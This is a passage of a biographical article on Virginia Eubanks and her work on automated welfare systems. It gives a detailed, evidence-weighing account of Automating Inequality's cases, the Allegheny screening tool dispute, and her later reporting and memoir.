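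Eubanks and Barbara Smith met through OKOP, after Smith learned that many of its members lived in her ward and got in touch to offer support. Eubanks had already assigned Smith's work to her students. When her colleague Alethia Jones invited her to co-edit the book, Eubanks was intimidated, and she told Feministing that she would not have dared to do it if she hadn't already known how kind and funny Smith was. One of the "crazily nerve-wracking" jobs was cutting Smith's essay "Toward a Black Feminist Criticism" to a handful of pages.

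Jones, Eubanks and Smith edited the book, which SUNY Press published in 2014. It covers forty years of Smith's career and combines old interviews, writings and papers from the movements with discussion of current feminist politics. It won the Lambda Literary Award for lesbian memoir or biography and the Judy Grahn Award for lesbian nonfiction.

Eubanks called the work her "master class in feminism". She particularly admired Smith's definition of feminism as a struggle to free all women, including poor, disabled and old women, a definition that clearly makes the computers in welfare offices a feminist subject.

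### New America and magazine writing

Eubanks held a Ford Academic Fellowship at New America from September 2014 to August 2015, dividing her time between New America and the university. Her CV then lists a New America Fellowship from September 2015 to August 2017, but a Social Science Research Council profile dates it to 2016–2017. The CV is probably right, because the Carey Institute, where she spent April 2016, described her then as a current fellow.

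Also in 2014, New America published *Data and Discrimination*, a collection of essays that Eubanks edited with Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Solon Barocas, two scholars of technology and inequality. The collection grew out of a session at that year's International Communication Association conference and covered discrimination by data in health, public utilities, public services and retail. Eubanks contributed an essay on big data and human rights.

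She was also moving from academic articles to journalism. Her first big piece, by her own account, was "Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance? Ask Poor Communities", published in *The American Prospect* in January 2014. Edward Snowden had recently exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, and she was frustrated that the debate centered on middle-class professionals. The people she worked with in Troy were not surprised by the revelations, because the government had always watched them. She argued that governments try out new surveillance where people have few rights, as in the welfare system or in Afghanistan, and later use it more widely.

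One of her examples was Maine Governor Paul LePage's release of data on where people had used EBT cards, as part of a campaign to ban their use in liquor stores and strip clubs. Eubanks pointed out that such a place might have the only cash machine in the neighborhood. She generally supported open data, but thought that people on public assistance were already far too visible. The example supports her claim that poor people have less privacy, but it is weaker support for the prediction, because companies tracked ordinary shoppers online without first testing the methods on welfare clients.

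Her other articles covered the banks that profit from food stamp cards, the Veterans Affairs scandal and, in *The Nation* in June 2015, high-tech cuts to welfare. Her reporting also led her to state some claims more cautiously. In a December 2013 post, she had written that Indiana's system denied services to more than 700,000 people. In March 2015, after more interviews there, she told inSocialWork that between 150,000 and 700,000 had lost benefits.

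By then she was also working on Skid Row in Los Angeles with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a group opposed to police surveillance. One member told her she was like an embedded journalist, but with social movements instead of the military, which she took as a great compliment. Reporters embedded with movements or armies get access and trust, but they also tend to see events from their hosts' side.

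As her methods changed, Eubanks's planned book went from a history of computers in public services in 2013 to a work of reporting by 2016. By then it was under contract to St. Martin's Press, with cases in Indiana, California and Pennsylvania.

### Our Data Bodies

While writing the book, Eubanks co-led a study of privacy among low-income adults that was the basis of a project called Our Data Bodies. The Digital Trust Foundation gave the study $703,600 for July 2015 to June 2018, more than 80 times as much as OKOP's three grants combined. Her co-leaders were Gangadharan, at the London School of Economics, and Joseph Turow, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania.

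The team planned participatory research with the Center for Community Transitions in Charlotte, Allied Media Projects in Detroit, and the Los Angeles Community Action Network with Stop LAPD Spying. They also planned a nationally representative survey. In both, they would study how poor and working-class people understood their right and ability to control their personal data in areas including public assistance, housing, jobs and criminal justice. Besides academic work, the team promised a popular guide to data and discrimination and a workbook of exercises for community groups.

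The survey could correct a weakness of the Troy research, which had covered the residents of only one building. It could also serve as a check on the partners' findings, because a group that campaigns against police spying is likely to find people who are angry about it, while a national sample would include people who do not mind or have never thought about it. The local research could turn up problems that nobody writing a questionnaire would have known to ask about, as the women at the YWCA had done.

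Gangadharan went on to co-lead Our Data Bodies. She later contributed to a toolkit that uses popular education to help workers discuss technology in their workplaces. The DAIR Institute describes the toolkit on its *Building Worker Power in the Digital Age* page.

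## Automating Inequality and the writing that followed

St. Martin's Press published *Automating Inequality* in January 2018. Eubanks told the University at Albany that the project had taken eight years, which would include her archival work in 2013 and her New America fellowship. In Troy she had studied women she knew and worked with, but for this book she went as a reporter to Indiana, Los Angeles and the Pittsburgh area, where public agencies used software to make part of a decision about poor people. She interviewed officials and people affected by the results, who she said took "incredible risks" in sharing their stories. In Pennsylvania, where she reported for a year, the child welfare agency invited her in and its managers answered her questions.

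### Indiana

Under Governor Mitch Daniels, Indiana privatized and automated the system that processed applications and decided who would get food stamps, Medicaid and cash benefits. Eubanks writes in *Automating Inequality* that the state aimed to maximize efficiency and eliminate fraud by breaking the bond between caseworkers and clients. Workers now handled separate tasks instead of following a family's case.

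The new computer system treated any mistake as a "failure to cooperate", according to a description of the book that the Social Science Research Council reproduces. The state denied one million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three years. One woman lost her benefits while she was dying.

The figure of one million denials overstates what automation did. If denials rose by 54%, the state had already been denying about 650,000 applications every three years, so the increase was roughly 350,000. A recession also began during this period, and more applications would have meant more denials even under the old system.

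The contract is better evidence against the state. It made call center response time a key measure of performance, but not the accuracy of decisions, so the contractor had little reason to help applicants correct their forms. Eubanks went further and called the modernization a "high-tech Trojan horse" for an old-fashioned effort to cut benefits, as Wykstra (2018) reported in a review. The contract terms show that the state didn't make accuracy a priority, but they don't show that it wanted people to lose their benefits.

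### Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranked homeless people by vulnerability, using their answers to a survey. Those ranked most vulnerable had priority for housing. The registry held tens of thousands of people, and there were far too few homes for them.

A city in that position has to choose somehow, and putting the most vulnerable people first is easier to defend than a lottery or a queue. But the survey put even people who never got a home at risk. According to *Let them eat data*, Socialist Worker's review of the book, agencies could share the answers with the police without consent or a warrant, and respondents did not necessarily know this. Ranking people by vulnerability gives them an incentive to disclose whatever makes them vulnerable, which may include things they would not want the police to know.

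### Allegheny County

The third case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh has used since August 2016. It is a predictive risk model, a statistical model that scores people or cases by the estimated chance of a future event. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains how it works.

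When someone reports suspected neglect to the child welfare hotline, a call screener reviews the allegation and the family's records, then runs the tool. The tool uses the family's past contact with child welfare, the courts, the jail and other county systems, along with the child's birth record. It does not use race. For each child in the home, it estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The screener sees only the highest of the children's scores, on a scale from 1 to 20, and recommends whether to investigate. Investigators never see the score. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the statutory definition of abuse, so the score matters only for other reports, most of which concern neglect.

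The highest and lowest scores have more influence. In a review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explained that a score of 18 or more made an investigation the default if a child under 16 was in the home. A score of 12 or less made no investigation the default if there was no child under 7. Supervisors could override either default and regularly did.

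Eubanks objected above all to the data. The county's files record therapy or drug treatment at a public clinic but not treatment that a parent pays for privately, so two families with the same troubles can get different scores. A review of the book, also titled *Automating Inequality*, notes that the hotline calls that start the process seem to be racially biased and are sometimes malicious. It adds that signs of neglect, such as a lack of food or a utility shutoff, are hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of poverty.

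### The digital poorhouse

Together, these tools form what Eubanks calls a "digital poorhouse". In the nineteenth century, American counties often sent people who needed help to a poorhouse. A later movement, scientific charity, investigated applicants to decide who deserved aid. Eubanks argues that automated systems continue this history, calling them "more evolution than revolution". In her view, they hide poverty from the middle class and give the country the "ethical distance" to decide which families will eat, who will have a home and which families the state will break up. *The Digital Poorhouse* (Eubanks, 2018), an excerpt in *Harper's Magazine*, extends the argument to automated decisions about policing and jobs.

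The poorhouse comparison fits Indiana best, because the system there turned people away. It is harder to apply to Allegheny County, where Eubanks considered the managers intelligent and committed to protecting children, so her argument there has to be that well-meaning people can run a poorhouse. Poorhouses also deterred people from asking for help. Researchers could test whether a risk model does the same by making parents avoid public drug treatment for fear of raising their scores.

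Eubanks's main remedies in the book are political. She calls for a guaranteed income and a movement led by poor people, in the tradition of the Poor People's Campaign that Martin Luther King Jr. was organizing when he died. She also drafted a do-no-harm oath for the people who build such systems. She proposed asking whether any new tool increases poor people's control over their own lives, and whether the public would tolerate it if it were aimed at people who are not poor.

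The second question is hard for Allegheny County. To treat all families alike, the model would need records from private therapists and insurers, which middle-class parents would probably refuse to hand over.

### The county's reply

*Wired* published an excerpt about the screening tool on January 15, 2018, and the county published a response on January 31. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says Eubanks's piece had "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks (2018) answered on her website on February 16.

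One dispute was about her statement that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation", which the county called false. Eubanks replied that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The county's own page supports her, since it says that allegations with the highest scores "must be investigated".

The county also rejected the charge that the tool targets poor families. Eubanks quoted Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data analysis office, as telling her, "We definitely oversample the poor," though Dalton added that the data could still help protect children. Eubanks pointed out that, by the county's own account, using public services raised the score for 55% of families, though this figure does not measure how much the scores rose. The county had published the variables but not their weights, and Eubanks asked for the weights so that outsiders could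 check. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, however, quotes a 2018 evaluation commissioned by the county as finding that stakeholders "overwhelmingly applauded" the county's efforts to be transparent.

Eubanks's argument about errors was weaker. The county had acknowledged that 30% of the cases with the highest scores went no further, and she took this as a sign of an unacceptably high error rate. But supervisors seem likely to have dismissed these cases before anyone had visited the family. If so, the figure measures only how often they disagreed with the tool, and sometimes the supervisor may have been wrong.

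### What later studies found

The county makes its case by comparing the new system with the old one, under which screeners could look up the same records but had little guidance on how to use them. According to the county's analysis, those screeners had dismissed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University evaluated the tool under a contract with the county. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the study compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 referred afterward. The county announced in *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019) that the tool and accompanying policy changes had made screening more accurate and reduced racial disparities.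 A before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the tool's effects from those of other changes in the same years.

The 2026 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues covers nearly 80,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2019. Before the tool, screeners investigated referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The tool reduced that gap by about 3 points, and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. The removal result is more convincing because the researchers could use abuse reports, which the county always investigates, as a comparison group. The study is not independent, since two of its three authors had helped build the tool.

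University researchers who had no part in building the tool reached a less favorable conclusion. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the tool alone would have made more racially disparate decisions, and that workers reduced the disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that nobody designed the tool to work alone. Both results can be true, since screeners with the tool may do better than either screeners or the tool alone. If so, the county should be careful about limiting screeners' discretion, which Eubanks had warned about in 2018.

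Screeners do seem to use that discretion. In the tool's first year, a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the workers ignored middling scores and seldom changed a decision to fit the score.

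An experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, is also encouraging for supporters of such tools. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?* (2025), gave workers access to a similar score for randomly chosen referrals. Access reduced both the number of children who went to the hospital with injuries and racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. However, only 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the estimates of racial disparity are imprecise.

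Most of the evidence on race favors the county. But Eubanks's main charge was about poverty, which these studies examine much less. The Colorado researchers found no socioeconomic disparity in investigations. In a comparison across counties, however, predictive models could reduce interventions among over-represented minorities while increasing them among poor children generally, though the results varied considerably by county.

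It is also hard to define a correct decision in these studies. Rittenhouse and colleagues judge errors by whether a child was later removed from home. If investigators and judges sometimes mistake poverty for neglect, a model that predicts their decisions well will repeat the mistake and still look accurate.

The people involved remained uneasy about the tool. In interviews described in the county's 2024 review, screeners did not know what data went into the score, and some reran the tool with slightly different information to find out. The review also covers discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, some of whom thought the money would be better spent on families. The county considered many of their concerns unjustified and noted that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. Like the woman in Troy who faced the back of her caseworker's monitor,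 families cannot see their scores, according to an Associated Press investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the tool has also come under legal scrutiny over its use of disability information. The county still used it as of October 2026. The current web page of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model actually predicts court-ordered removal, which is different because some harmed children stay at home.

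### Prizes and public attention

*Automating Inequality* won Fordham University's McGannon Center Book Prize for 2018 and the Lillian Smith Book Award in 2019. It was also a finalist for the 2018 Goddard Riverside Stephan Russo Book Prize for Social Justice. Eubanks's CV gives these years and lists translations into five languages. Louise Russell-Prywata reviewed the book for the London School of Economics. She found it valuable and compelling, and praised its sensitivity to the people in it.

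The book gave Eubanks an audience among policymakers. Her website lists a special hearing on "Automating Inequality" at the Dutch House of Representatives in January 2019. That March, in Wellington, she and the philosopher Tim Dare discussed whether New Zealand was automating inequality. Dare had co-written the ethical review that approved the Allegheny tool. Eubanks also appeared in *Coded Bias*, a 2020 documentary about bias in algorithms.

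### Reporting and oral history

Eubanks's next investigations were closely related to the book's subject. "Zombie Debts Are Hounding Struggling Americans", which *The Guardian* published in October 2019, was about government attempts to collect old debts from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The article was a finalist for a New York journalism prize for business features. An automated system can harm people this way long after they have left welfare, because overpayment records last longer than most people keep the papers they would need to dispute them.

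In July 2021 Eubanks and Alexandra Mateescu reported for *The Guardian* on an app that puts caregivers under digital surveillance. The article was part of the series "Automating Care", for which both were consulting editors. She helped raise the money, choose the topics and train staff reporters.

She was also collecting oral histories with Andrea Quijada of the University of New Mexico. A $160,000 grant from the Open Society Foundations partly funded the project, which was planned for 2021 to 2024. They intended to record people in 12 countries, including Kenya, Finland and the Philippines, whose access to food, housing or money depended on digital systems. They planned a book, two documentaries for Al Jazeera English and a series of articles for *The Guardian*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, where Eubanks was a scholar-in-residence in 2022, described the interviews as in progress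 that year. In August 2026, the biography on Eubanks's website listed the book, *Not a Number: Global Stories from the Automated Welfare State*, as forthcoming.

### *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving*

The memoir, *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving: Lessons on Love, Care, and Survival*, came out first, published by Farrar, Straus and Giroux on August 11, 2026. In October 2015, attackers severely beat Eubanks's partner, whom she calls J. in the book, near their home in Troy. J. developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and Eubanks became J.'s caregiver. She later developed what clinicians call collateral PTSD, which is common among caregivers.

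The introduction to *Automating Inequality* had already told part of this story, describing how the couple's health insurer stopped paying claims after the attack. Eubanks suspected that an algorithm had flagged them for fraud, but she could not prove it. The memoir includes the suspended insurance in a longer list of failures, which Eubanks's website summarizes as police disinterest, inadequate medical care, lost income and endless paperwork. Software is a small part of that list, and the memoir's larger complaint is that institutions leave the work of recovery to relatives and then make it harder. The Kirkus review of *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving* cites an estimate that 59 million Americans provide this kind of care, most of it unpaid.

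The book combines memoir, reporting and instruction, with notes, a bibliography and a list of resources. Eubanks consulted scientists, therapists and trauma theorists, but found the most useful advice in an old lifesaving manual. According to the manual, a rescuer grabbed by the throat should go limp and sink, because a drowning swimmer will let go of anything that no longer floats. She later took courses in kayak self-rescue, winter survival, map reading and lifeguarding, and wrote about them at length.

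Kirkus and *Publishers Weekly* both gave the memoir starred reviews, and Kirkus called it an "eloquent, well-buttressed plea for improved support for trauma survivors". *The New York Times* found its effect "profoundly moving", and *The Wall Street Journal* called it candid and "sometimes seething". The newspaper quotations come from Eubanks's website, which features the most favorable lines. The *Journal*'s reviewer concluded from the book that rescues are safest when a team carries them out.
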